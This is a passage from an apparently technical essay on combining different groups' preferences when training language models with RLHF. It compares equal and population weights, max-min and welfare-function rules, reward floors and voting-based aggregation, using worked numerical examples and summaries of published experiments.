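|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 39% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.20 | 48% | 29% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 53% | 73% | 25% |
| 0.30 | 57% | 95% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 74% | over 99.9% | 50% |

The balance tips where the weighted gaps are equal. If *g*<sub>A</sub> and *g*<sub>B</sub> are the sizes of the two gaps, this happens at

$$w_A=\frac{g_B}{g_A+g_B}=\frac{0.85}{2.94+0.85}=0.22$$

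Equal weights are far from this point, so they strongly favour A. With the weaker penalty, moving A's weight from 0.2 to 0.3, which a developer might regard as a small adjustment, raises X from 29 to 95 per cent.

If the gaps measure how much people care, someone who wants to maximize total satisfaction could reasonably think A should prevail, because its preference is stronger. But B's small gap could also come from careless choices or disagreement within B.

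The reference policy also affects the result. If it produced X only 10 per cent of the time, the model tuned with equal weights and β = 1 would produce X 24 per cent of the time instead of 74. With β = 0.1, it would still produce X more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

### Group boundaries and group sizes

Equal weights also make the result depend on how finely the developer divides people. In the worked conflict, splitting group B into two clusters with identical reward functions doubles its weight relative to A's, and further splits eventually change the winner:

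| Clusters made from group B | Weight on A | X with β = 1 | X with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 60% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 53% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 48% | 29% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 45% | 10% |

Halpern and colleagues describe a similar problem with duplicate responses in ordinary reward training. Including many paraphrases of one answer among the candidates can change the learned rewards of other answers. One proposed remedy gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others, so that another copy adds little influence.

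Weighting groups by population share does much the same for people. When a group splits, its weight splits too, and the combined reward stays the same. But a majority then wins every conflict in which the reward gaps are equal. A minority wins only if the ratio of its gap to the majority's is greater than the ratio of the majority's size to its own, so against an 80 per cent majority it needs a gap more than four times as large. If the majority chooses its preferred response 73 per cent of the time, the minority must choose its own more than 98 per cent of the time. If the majority's figure is 90 per cent, the minority's must exceed 99.98 per cent.

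Weighting groups by their share of the population can still protect a minority with very strong preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 90 per cent of people prefer a response by half a point, while the other 10 per cent find it offensive and rate it 10.5 points below the alternative. The inoffensive response has the higher average reward, at 0.5 compared with −0.1. A single reward function fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons would favour the offensive response, which wins about 56 per cent of them.

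This protection depends on measuring the minority's gap accurately. In the example, the gap must exceed 4.5 points, which corresponds to about one contrary choice in 90. If the majority preferred the offensive response by a full point, the minority's gap would have to exceed 9 points, or about one contrary choice in 8,000. A small group's data could hardly establish a gap that large, because a few mistaken clicks would make it look much smaller.

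When no group has a majority, the largest group can still lose. Shirali and colleagues analyse a survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Democrats made up 48 per cent of respondents, Republicans 45 per cent, and people with no stated leaning 7 per cent. The researchers estimated each group's rewards from its answers and weighted them by group size. The top-ranked answer was "not at all likely", which was the Republicans' first choice and the second choice of people with no leaning.

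### One set of weights for every prompt

A group's fixed weight is the same for every prompt, even though some prompts affect the group far more than others. Suppose a religious minority that makes up 20 per cent of users disagrees with the majority about how a chatbot should discuss the minority's burial customs and how much detail to put in a pasta recipe. On both prompts, each group chooses its preferred response 90 per cent of the time, so each group's reward function scores that response 2.20 points above the other.

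With share weights, the majority's response leads by 2.20 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.32 points on both prompts. With β = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the trained policy produces that response more than 99.9 per cent of the time on each prompt. Raising the minority's weight above one half would reverse both results. No fixed weights can give the minority its preferred response on burial customs and the majority its preferred recipe, even if both groups would accept that arrangement.

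Learned reward gaps may not reflect how much a prompt matters to each group. Someone can choose just as consistently about a recipe as about a funeral, and the learned gaps would then be equal. A defender of fixed weights can answer that accurate utilities would solve this problem. If burial customs matter much more to the minority, its gap on that prompt would be larger, and the weighted sum would take this into account. Harsanyi's theorem assumes such utilities. When the learned gaps do not reflect this difference, giving the minority more weight on burial customs may correct the error, though the developer would still have to decide which prompts affect which groups most.

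### Fairness before and after the draw

A policy can also choose at random which group's preferred response to give. Suppose response X is worth 1 to group A and 0 to group B, while response Y is worth 0 to A and 1 to B. If the policy chooses each half the time, both groups have an expected reward of 0.5. Economists would call this fair *ex ante* (before the draw), but *ex post* (after the draw) one group gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0.

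With equal weights, always choosing X, always choosing Y and tossing a coin all have the same total expected reward. The economist Peter Diamond, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), used a case like this against Harsanyi's theorem, arguing that a society should prefer the coin toss because it gives both people a fair chance. A weighted sum cannot express this preference. Harsanyi requires collective preferences to obey the axioms of expected utility, so a society that is indifferent between X and Y must also be indifferent between either of them and a coin toss.

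Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, replies by making the fairness of the procedure part of the outcome. Getting Y after a fair toss is then a different outcome from getting Y because somebody always decides in B's favour, and people can value the two differently. A weighted sum of those values can favour the toss. In RLHF, however, annotators usually compare texts, and can't tell from them how the system chose which to produce. To use Karni's approach, a developer would have to ask people about whole policies.

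The KL penalty also breaks the tie, but without regard to fairness. If X and Y have equal weighted rewards, training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If the reference policy produces X 90 per cent of the time, the trained policy will too, so each group's chance of getting its preferred response depends on the starting model.

Even when the reference policy is balanced, an equal lottery is fragile. The table shows how often X appears when A's weight rises slightly:

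| Weight on A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | any mixture |
| 0.51 | 50.5% | 55% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% | 100% |

Without a penalty, moving A's weight from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the policy from always choosing Y to always choosing X. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that under ordinary RLHF, when two groups are almost equal in size, a tiny shift in their population shares likewise changes which response the unpenalized policy always gives. The paper argues that the probability of a group's favourite response should instead reflect the group's share of the population. One rule that achieves this exactly is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and uses that person's favourite. A group with 51 per cent of the people would then get its response 51 per cent of the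 time.

How well a lottery treats people depends partly on how often they take part. Someone who asks 100 questions of this kind has about a 98 per cent chance of getting their preferred response at least 40 times, while someone who asks a single important question has only one chance to get theirs. If the groups disagree about whether a response is dangerous, a fair coin will still select that response half the time.

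The case for lotteries is stronger when people compete for something scarce or must all share one output. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) notes that some public schools and medical schools have used lotteries to admit students. A school with too few places has to turn somebody away, but a chatbot can write a different response for each user. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) describes a policy like this, in which a user's group memberships determine the probability of each response.

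### How defenders can respond

The strongest practical argument for a weighted sum is that it can favour compromises. Suppose A's rewards for X, Y and a third response, Z, are 4, 0 and 3, and B's are 0, 4 and 3. With equal weights, X and Y each score 2, while Z scores 3. If β = 0.1 and the reference policy is even, the merged policy produces Z more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and each group gets about 3 points. Choosing at random between the groups' own policies would almost never produce Z, and each group would average only about 2 points. Random dictatorship would never choose Z, because it is nobody's favourite. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their idea of proportionality ignores people's lower-ranked choices.

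The sum can rank the middle option last. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, one type of user wants long summaries, a second wants short ones and a third slightly prefers medium ones, with equal numbers of each. The first two types give their favourite length 4 points, medium 1 and the opposite length 0. The third gives medium 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries therefore average 1.33 points each, and medium ones average 1. A pooled reward would instead favour medium summaries, which Shirali and colleagues call promoting mediocrity. A developer who wants every type to get a positive reward might prefer the pooled result, since only medium summaries achieve that.

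Weights matter only when groups disagree. If every group prefers response X to response Y, X has the higher sum under any positive weights. If groups A and B agree on 90 per cent of prompts, the weights matter only on the other 10 per cent. This limits the harm, but it can also hide it, because a policy that gave A's preferred response in every disagreement would still give B its preferred response 90 per cent of the time.

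The argument also assumes that the reward functions have correctly learned what annotators agree on. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that a simple reward model, which scores responses by a weighted sum of fixed features, can rank Y above X even though every annotator prefers X. The model must fit all the comparisons with one set of feature weights, and weights that fit the other comparisons well can reverse a unanimous preference.

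Shirali and colleagues defend the weighted sum on more theoretical grounds. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum plus a constant ranks responses the same way whatever the unknown constants in the groups' rewards are. This rules out the max-min rule and the product of rewards. They regard the average over people as the natural choice, because any other weights count people unequally and need a strong justification. On this view, giving equal weights to groups of different sizes also needs a strong justification.

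A developer can still use the max-min rule after fixing the constants, as *MPO* (Wang et al.) does by basing each reward's zero on the reference policy. The proof also concerns the ranking of responses to a single prompt, so the weights can vary between prompts.

Shirali and colleagues also point out that the ranking from pooled training depends on which responses annotators happen to compare, even with unlimited data. The researchers could change the pooled ranking in 306 of 1,519 survey questions by altering how often each option appeared in comparisons, and the top choice changed in 136 of those. Averaging the groups' rewards avoids this problem if the developer can estimate those rewards accurately.

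Experiments give equal weights some support. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) trained three small language models to predict how different groups answer survey questions. They compared a plain average of the groups' rewards with adaptive weights, which increase for groups that have done badly so far. Adaptive weights improved the worst-off group's result by up to 28 per cent. But the plain average was competitive on two of the three models when the groups were countries and the model had to predict the share of people choosing each answer. This task probably understates how much weights matter when groups disagree more sharply, because a predicted distribution can lie between two groups' answers and partly satisfy both.

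The *MPO* experiments show that a goal can be served even when its weight is close to zero. Wang and colleagues merged policies trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, using an algorithm to find the weights that gave the best result for the worst-served goal. With β = 0.1, humour's weight was close to zero because the harmless policy was already fairly humorous. GPT judges still found the merged policy funnier than the starting model in 54 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties. A small group whose preferences overlap with a larger group's could likewise do well with very little weight.

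Finally, some conflicts have no compromise. If each possible response is worth 1 to one of the groups and 0 to the other, any rule will disappoint one group each time. A group's loss in a particular conflict therefore does not by itself show that the weighted sum treated it unfairly.

### What remains of the objection

The objection is more convincing when the same group loses repeatedly for no good reason. If groups A and B from the worked example had the same conflict on many prompts, equal weights with β = 0.1 would give B its preferred response about once in 36,000 responses. The developer could truthfully report that both groups had equal weight, even though their influence would be far from equal.

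Gopinadh and colleagues propose a standard of procedural fairness under which the design of the training objective must not systematically disadvantage any group. They apply it to averaging people's preferences in ordinary RLHF, but it is also useful for judging a weighted sum. If B loses because its members care less, a developer who wants to maximize total satisfaction can defend the result. That defence is not available if B loses because its annotators were less careful, or because an algorithm happened to divide A into several clusters. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question, and allow that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight. They also warn against treating a trained policy as a true representation of its users' collective interests.

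An arbitrary weight matters more in some conflicts than in others, and the developer can check how much it matters by calculating the weight at which the preferred response changes. In the worked example, A's response scores higher at any weight for A above 0.22, so choosing 0.4 or 0.6 makes little difference when the KL penalty is weak. If the two groups' gaps were equal, the preferred response would change at exactly one half, and the same choice would determine which group got its preferred response almost every time.

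## Replacing hand-set weights with a stated welfare rule

A developer can pick a welfare rule instead of a weight for each group. The rule sets how to trade one group's reward against another's, and the weights then follow from how well each group is doing. This replaces many separate decisions with one larger one about how much average reward to give up to help the groups that do worst.

### From the mean to the minimum

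Bakker and colleagues took their rules from a family in welfare economics that has a single parameter, α, for aversion to inequality:

$$W_\alpha=\left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha}+u_2^{1-\alpha}+\dots+u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here *u*<sub>i</sub> is the utility of person or group *i*. If α is 0, the score is the mean. If α is 1, the exponent is undefined and the rule becomes the geometric mean, which ranks responses by the product of their utilities. As α grows, the score approaches the lowest utility. With equal importance weights, the formula Xiong and Singh use for their targets belongs to the same family, with *p* = 1 − α.

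Suppose three responses have these utilities for two groups:

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Mean (α = 0) | Geometric mean (α = 1) | Minimum (α → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | **5.50** | 3.16 | 1.0 |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 4.75 | **4.58** | 3.5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | **4.0** |

A wins under the mean, B under the product and C under the minimum. B wins at every α between about 0.35 and 5.6, so a developer with a moderate aversion to inequality can choose B without knowing exactly how strong that aversion is.

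For small changes, each rule acts like a weighted sum in which group *i*'s weight is proportional to *u*<sub>i</sub> to the power −α. With α = 1, an extra point for group 2 counts 1.7 times as much as one for group 1 at response B, and ten times as much at response A, where group 2 is much worse off.

According to *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025), the theoretical justification for this family is that no other rules satisfy a set of standard conditions. For example, swapping two groups' utilities must leave the score unchanged, and multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number must leave the ranking unchanged. These conditions don't determine α or make separately learned rewards comparable, and under every rule except the mean, the ranking depends on where each group's zero is set.

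The formula also needs positive utilities, whereas learned rewards can be negative. Park and colleagues use a related family that averages exponentials of the rewards instead of powers. It accepts negative rewards, and its rankings stay the same if the developer adds the same constant to every group's rewards. Adding a constant to only one group's rewards can still change the winner.

### An early test with consensus statements

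Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom and divided them into 746 small groups. Members wrote short opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters then drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, and the members rated how far they agreed with each one on a seven-point scale.

The system used a single reward model for all members. It took the question, one member's written opinion and a candidate statement as input, and predicted how much that member would agree with the statement. Changing the opinion changed the score, so the same model could represent people who disagreed. For each set of opinions, the language model wrote 16 candidates. The reward model scored every candidate for every member, and a welfare rule combined these scores to choose a statement. Because the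 rule only ranked finished statements, the researchers could change it without retraining anything. They varied α at random while collecting training data and used the members' mean score in their main tests.

In more than 70 per cent of comparisons, groups preferred the selected statements to those from models that had only received written instructions. Each participant also rated several statements and the other members' opinions, and the best-rated statement beat the best-rated opinion 65 per cent of the time.

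About half the questions divided the group. On these, every member at least somewhat agreed with the system's statement in 40.8 per cent of rounds, compared with 31.9 per cent when the same fine-tuned language model wrote statements without the scoring and selection step. Selection therefore seems to have helped, although Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen statements may simply have been better written.

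The researchers also tested whether the statements reflected the members' actual opinions by sometimes leaving one or two of a group's five opinions out of the process without telling anyone. Members whose opinions were left out rated their agreement 0.47 points lower on average than the others, but they rated the statements' quality about the same. A system that produced generally agreeable text would not have caused this difference.

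The researchers then compared the mean, the product and the minimum, and found that no rule reliably beat the others on the measure it was meant to maximize. The only statistically significant difference was in the opposite direction, with statements chosen by the mean receiving higher minimum ratings than those chosen by the minimum. Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing by the mean already helped the strongest dissenters, so the rules produced similar outcomes.

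The reward model's training may also have contributed. It used only pairs of statements rated by the same person, which leaves the level of each person's scores undetermined. Errors in those levels can change how statements rank by their minimum score, but not by their mean. The minimum also depends on a single prediction, so its error isn't averaged with others as it would be in the mean.

Bakker and colleagues stated their family of rules, counted every member equally and tested three versions. Chakraborty and colleagues overlook this when they apply the phrase "arbitrary manners" to the work. Bakker and colleagues did make two choices mainly for convenience. They reported results for the mean because it was easier to interpret, and they assumed for simplicity that utilities were comparable between people. Choosing the mean made no detectable difference to the outcome, but the experiment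 gives little support for assuming that utilities are comparable.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues argue for the max-min rule, which chooses the policy whose worst-off group does best. Their training procedure works as follows:

1. Learn a reward function for each group, using expectation-maximization if the groups are unknown.
2. Estimate each group's average reward under the current policy.
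3. Find the group with the lowest average.
4. Update the policy to increase that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.
5. Return to step 2.

If an update helps the worst-off group enough, another group becomes the worst off and determines the next update. Over many rounds, each group's share of the updates acts roughly like a weight.

Like every efficient policy, the max-min policy maximizes some weighted sum of the groups' rewards. Wang and colleagues prove in *MPO* that its weights are those that minimize the highest achievable sum. In the earlier example, where one response gave two groups 3 and 0 and another gave them 0 and 2, the highest achievable sum is 1.5 with equal weights but only 1.2 with the max-min weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Max-min training therefore still uses weights, but the optimizer finds them.

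Chakraborty and colleagues tested the procedure on Tulu2-7B with three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the original model's, judging by each group's preferences. The table gives the trained model's win rate (%) for the first and second group in each pair. The ratios give the number of users from each group whose comparisons trained the pooled reward.

| Pair | Max-min | Pooled reward, 1:1 | Pooled reward, 10:1 |
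|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| 2 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| 3 | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Max-min training improved the second group's result by 10 to 15 percentage points over a pooled reward at 10:1, without harming the first group. But the paper describes the max-min reward functions as learned from equal numbers of users, so this comparison changes both the method and the mix of data. The second group gained 2 to 8 points over a pooled reward at 1:1, and the first gained less than 2. The test had only 50 prompts, so each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though its direction is the same in all three pairs.

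The experiment also lacks the most important comparison here, which is with a hand-weighted sum of the same group reward functions. All the baselines used pooled rewards, so the gains could come from learning separate functions, from the max-min rule, or from both. Giving each group's function a weight of one half might have worked just as well.

### Comparing the average, the minimum and adaptive weights

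In *APPA*, Srewa and colleagues compare ways of combining the same group rewards. They trained models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters to answer survey questions as different groups would. The groups were countries in one survey and US demographic groups in the other. The models either predicted what share of a group would choose each answer or ranked the answers by popularity. Each group's reward measured how closely the model's output matched that group's preferences, from 0 to 1.

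The researchers compared the mean of the group rewards, the minimum and their own adaptive method. The adaptive method keeps a running score *h*<sub>g</sub> for each group, made up of 80 per cent of its previous value and 20 per cent of the latest average reward. It then calculates weights:

$$w_g=\frac{e^{(1-h_g)/T}}{\sum_{g'}e^{(1-h_{g'})/T}},\qquad T=0.1$$

If two groups have running scores of 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. If the second score rises to 0.78, the weights become 0.45 and 0.55. Another formula then combines the weighted rewards, and its result is close to an ordinary weighted sum when there are many groups. If all the groups' rewards are almost equal, the method switches to the plain mean.

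The table shows the results for ranking answers. The first number in each cell is the average score across groups, and the second is the worst-off group's score.

| Groups and model | Mean | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
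| Demographic, Gemma-2-2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| Demographic, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| Demographic, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

Using the minimum rule instead of the mean raised the worst-off group's score in all six cases and lowered the average in three. The adaptive method gave the worst-off group its best score in four cases, and the minimum rule did in the other two.

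The minimum rule did less well when the models predicted the share of people choosing each answer. In three of four cases with the two larger models, the worst-off group scored slightly lower under the minimum rule than under the mean. Srewa and colleagues argue that training with the minimum rule can stall because each step discards the other groups' rewards. Choosing a welfare rule doesn't settle how to train a model that scores well on it.

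The 28 per cent gain for the worst-off group, mentioned earlier, matches the first row of the table, where the score was 0.359 under the mean and 0.461 with adaptive weights. Preliminary fine-tuning on each question's most common answer had lowered the original model's score from 0.434 to 0.329. Training with the mean recovered only part of that loss, while adaptive weights raised the score above its original level. For the same model on the demographic survey, the gain was only 2 per cent.

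These experiments are still better evidence on combining rewards than the max-min tests, because every method used the same group rewards. But the models were small, the questions were multiple-choice, and the paper gives no error ranges. Both training and the final test used a separate model's predictions of the groups' preferences as the target.

The researchers also set some of the adaptive method's numbers by hand. They fixed the temperature *T*, the 80 per cent memory and the threshold for switching to the mean, and left exploring them more fully for later work. A higher temperature would make the weights more equal, and a lower one would concentrate them on the worst-off group. The developer therefore still decides how strongly the weights respond to inequality, but no longer sets each group's weight.

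### A high average with a floor for each group

Another approach is to maximize average reward on the condition that no group falls below a minimum level. With a low enough floor, the result is the same as maximizing average reward alone. If all groups share one floor and the developer raises it as high as any policy can satisfy, the result is a max-min policy.

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, analyse a version with a target population and one protected group:

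$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_1]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_2]\ge J_{\min}$$

The target population's reward is *r*₁, the protected group's reward is *r*₂, and *J*<sub>min</sub> is the protected group's floor. To enforce the floor, the optimizer trains on *r*₁ + λ*r*₂, where λ is the weight on the protected group. If the group is already above the floor, λ is zero. Otherwise the optimizer increases λ until the group just reaches the floor.

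Suppose response X is worth 2 to the target population and 0 to the protected group, while response Y is worth 0 to the target population and 1 to the protected group. The reference policy makes them equally likely, and β is 1. Without a floor, the best policy chooses X 88 per cent of the time, which gives the protected group an average of 0.12. A floor of 0.4 requires choosing Y 40 per cent of the time, which the optimizer achieves with λ at about 1.6.

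If β is 0.1, the same floor requires a λ of about 1.96. A developer who kept the old weight of 1.6 would leave the protected group with an average of only 0.02. Setting a floor avoids this problem because the developer specifies the result and the optimizer recalculates the weight when training conditions change.

*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to many overlapping groups in general reinforcement learning. It treats the problem as a game between a learner and a regulator. In each round, the learner finds a good policy for the current weights, and the regulator then increases the weights of groups below the floor. The final solution mixes the policies from all rounds. In simulated networks, the solution's average shortfall from the floor was small for every group.

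A policy can meet a welfare floor for every broad group while failing people who belong to two of them. Suppose young city residents and old rural residents each get 10 points, while young rural residents and old city residents get 0. If the four groups are equally large, then young people, old people, city residents and rural residents all average 5. The policy would meet a floor of 4 for each broad group even though half the people get 0. Eaton and colleagues point out that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of characteristics, so their algorithms search for groups below the floor instead of checking every combination.

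Developers can also set minimum scores for different qualities of a response. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies training that maximizes one main objective while keeping others above set thresholds. Xiong and Singh account for both qualities and groups by giving each group its own region of acceptable results. One of their goals is to find a policy whose results are as close as possible to the region all groups accept.

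Latham and Moharrami note that the unknown constants in a group's rewards can determine whether the group reaches a fixed reward floor. As an alternative, they mention requiring a certain improvement over the reference policy, which makes the constants cancel. If only one group is protected, this requirement also doesn't involve comparing that group's rewards with the target population's.

Floors on average reward leave some harms unaddressed. A religious minority could reach its floor through good answers about cooking and homework while getting poor ones about its burial customs. Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee does not apply to individual prompts or responses. The developer also has to justify a floor, just as they would a weight. If they set several floors too high, there may be no policy that satisfies them all.

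### How much control the worst-off group gets

The most common objection to the max-min rule is that it ignores everyone except the worst-off group. It ranks a policy that gives two groups 4 points each above one that gives them 100 and 3.9, even if the first group contains 99 per cent of the population. Defenders can reply that the rule doesn't require equality. Eaton and colleagues observe that the worst-off group under a max-min policy does at least as well as any group would under a policy that rewards all groups equally. But this doesn't justify sacrificing a very large gain for one group to give another a tiny one. A rule with a moderate α would choose the second policy, as would one with a floor of 3.9 or less.

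Even if the groups' rewards are on the right scales, random measurement errors affect which group appears worst off. Suppose ten groups are equally well off, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors of equal typical size. The lowest estimate will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too low, and the developer would concentrate training on a group that only appears to be behind. This is especially likely to happen to small groups because their estimates are less precise. For this reason, Mukherjee and colleagues question whether max-min training stays fair when a minority supplies little data.

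A developer can reduce this risk by collecting more comparisons from small groups, or by checking whether the worst-off group stays the same when the reward functions are trained on different samples. Latham and Moharrami propose a cautious version of their method that allows for uncertainty in the estimated rewards. Its margin of safety is larger when the data are sparse, which protects the group but reduces the target population's welfare more.

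Unlike equal weights, the max-min rule doesn't give a group more influence when an algorithm splits it into several clusters with identical reward functions, because the minimum stays the same. But it is more sensitive than equal weights to whether the algorithm separates out a few people with unusual preferences. A cluster of ten such people may determine the policy. The developer therefore needs a reason for treating them as a group, such as a preference that persists in comparisons not used in training.

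### Choosing among the rules

Replacing hand-set weights with a rule still requires a value judgment. Wu and Bodhwani argue that population weighting, equal weighting, consensus and max-min express different moral priorities. They suggest that in high-stakes settings the choice may need justification through public participation or institutions, and that predictive accuracy alone should not decide it. A developer could also try several values of α and keep the one that favours a preferred group, which would be no better than choosing the weights directly.

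A stated welfare rule makes the judgment about how to balance groups easier to examine. With 20 groups, hand-set weights involve 19 choices once the total is fixed, and any of them could favour a particular group. A rule with one parameter, α, applies the same formula to every group, and people can discuss α before they know which groups will gain from it. The developer must still decide whether a group's size should count, because giving equal weight to groups of different sizes gives unequal weight to the people in them.

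A developer can also infer from past decisions what rule people seem to follow. In the three-response example, someone who prefers B to A has an α above about 0.35, and someone who prefers B to C has an α below about 5.6. Shapira and colleagues report work on how much data a developer needs to learn such rules from earlier choices. Learning a rule this way can make it explicit, but it doesn't show that the earlier choices were fair.

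Kim, Moondra and colleagues suggest producing a small set of policies instead of choosing a rule in advance. For every rule between the minimum and the mean, at least one policy in the set must reach a chosen fraction of the best possible score under that rule. In the three-response example, B reaches 86 per cent of the best score under the mean, 100 under the product and 88 under the minimum, so a developer who needs only 85 per cent could choose B without deciding among the rules.

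Their algorithm begins with a rule close to the minimum and finds its best policy. It then moves towards the mean and keeps the same policy for as long as that policy is guaranteed to reach the required fraction. When the guarantee runs out, the algorithm finds the best policy for the new rule and continues. The number of policies needed is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\ln\kappa}{\ln(1/q)}$$

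where *q* is the required fraction and κ is the highest possible reward divided by the lowest. The best achievable score can rise by at most a factor of κ between the minimum and the mean, and the algorithm adds a policy only after a rise of roughly 1/*q*. The limit doesn't depend on the number of groups, although the rewards must all be positive.

The researchers tested this on a maternal health programme run by ARMMAN, a non-profit in India. Health workers can phone only some of the women each week, and different policies favour women of different ages and education levels. One policy reached at least 92.4 per cent of the best score under every rule they checked, and a pair of policies reached 98.2 per cent. A pair chosen at random reached 54.5 per cent. In a simulated disaster with 12 groups of neighbourhoods, one policy reached 70.6 per cent and a set of four reached 99.8 per cent.

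Kim, Moondra and colleagues did not test language models, and in these two experiments they selected from existing policies. Training several complete language models would cost much more, although merging policies trained for individual groups could reduce the cost. Small changes in the rule can also produce very different policies, so two policies with similar scores may treat a particular group quite differently. Someone still has to choose between them, but can do so by comparing what each group would get.

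## Combining rankings instead of reward values

The welfare rules above depend on the size of each group's rewards, which can be estimated only roughly from comparisons. Voting rules don't need a common scale because they use only the order in which people rank the options, but they discard information about how strongly people feel.

### The vote inside a pooled reward

Ordinary RLHF already behaves like a voting rule under ideal conditions. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative:

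$$\mathrm{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]$$

If the developer has unlimited comparisons, and the reward model can give each response any score, a pooled Bradley-Terry reward ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof:

1. At the minimum of the training loss, a small change to *r*(*y*) makes no difference to the loss, so the derivative is zero. This means that the average win rate the model predicts for *y* equals its actual average win rate: $\mathbb{E}_z[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))]=\mathbb{E}_z[P(y\succ z)]$.
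2. The right-hand side is the Borda score of *y*.
3. The left-hand side rises whenever *r*(*y*) rises, because σ is an increasing function. A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the equation in the first step in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments.

The Borda rule favours responses that most people find acceptable over responses that some love and others hate. Critics object that this rewards blandness. Some developers replace the annotators' answers on each pair with the majority's choice before training. The reward then follows the Copeland rule instead, which counts how many other responses each response beats by a majority, so a 51–49 win counts as much as a 99–1 win.

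### How a reward model can overrule everyone

If everyone prefers X to Y, X also has the higher Borda score, so a pooled reward under ideal conditions respects unanimous preferences. Real reward models cannot score each response independently, because they calculate every score from the same parameters. As mentioned earlier, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that linear reward models, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features, can therefore fail to respect unanimous preferences when trained with the Bradley-Terry loss or many similar losses.

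*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with an example that needs only one person. In the version below, the person gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1. The model has to learn these weights from the person's choices, but the squares of its own weights must add up to 1.

| Response | Features | Person's score | Learned reward |
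|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The person prefers C to B, but the model ranks B higher. This happens because two of the three comparisons involve A, which differs from B and C mainly in the first feature, so the model reduces its loss most by putting nearly all its limited weight on that feature.

Disagreement between people can have the same effect even without an explicit limit on the weights. Any large reward gap on a disputed pair incurs a heavy loss from the people who prefer the lower-scored option, which keeps the weights small. The model may then misrank a pair on which everyone agrees.

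More flexible reward models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy construct failures for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks with one hidden layer. They also prove that, under further assumptions, linear models respect unanimity if the differences between compared responses are equally large and cover all directions equally. Ge and colleagues design a voting rule that builds on Copeland scores and considers only rankings that respect every unanimous preference. The failures are all constructed examples, so they don't show how often real reward models overrule a unanimous preference.

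Learning a separate reward function for each group offers only partial protection. A sum with positive weights preserves any preference that all the groups' functions share, but the example shows that a function can get even one person's preferences wrong.

### Ranking policies instead of responses

In the earlier example of three responses, group 1 scored a, b and c at 4, 0 and 3, while group 2 scored them at 0, 1 and 0.6. A Borda count on the responses uses only the order of these scores, so it gave a three-way tie, although c was a good compromise. Alamdari and colleagues avoid this loss of information by ranking policies instead of responses. A policy can randomise, so a group's ranking of policies shows, for example, whether it prefers c to a coin toss between a and b.

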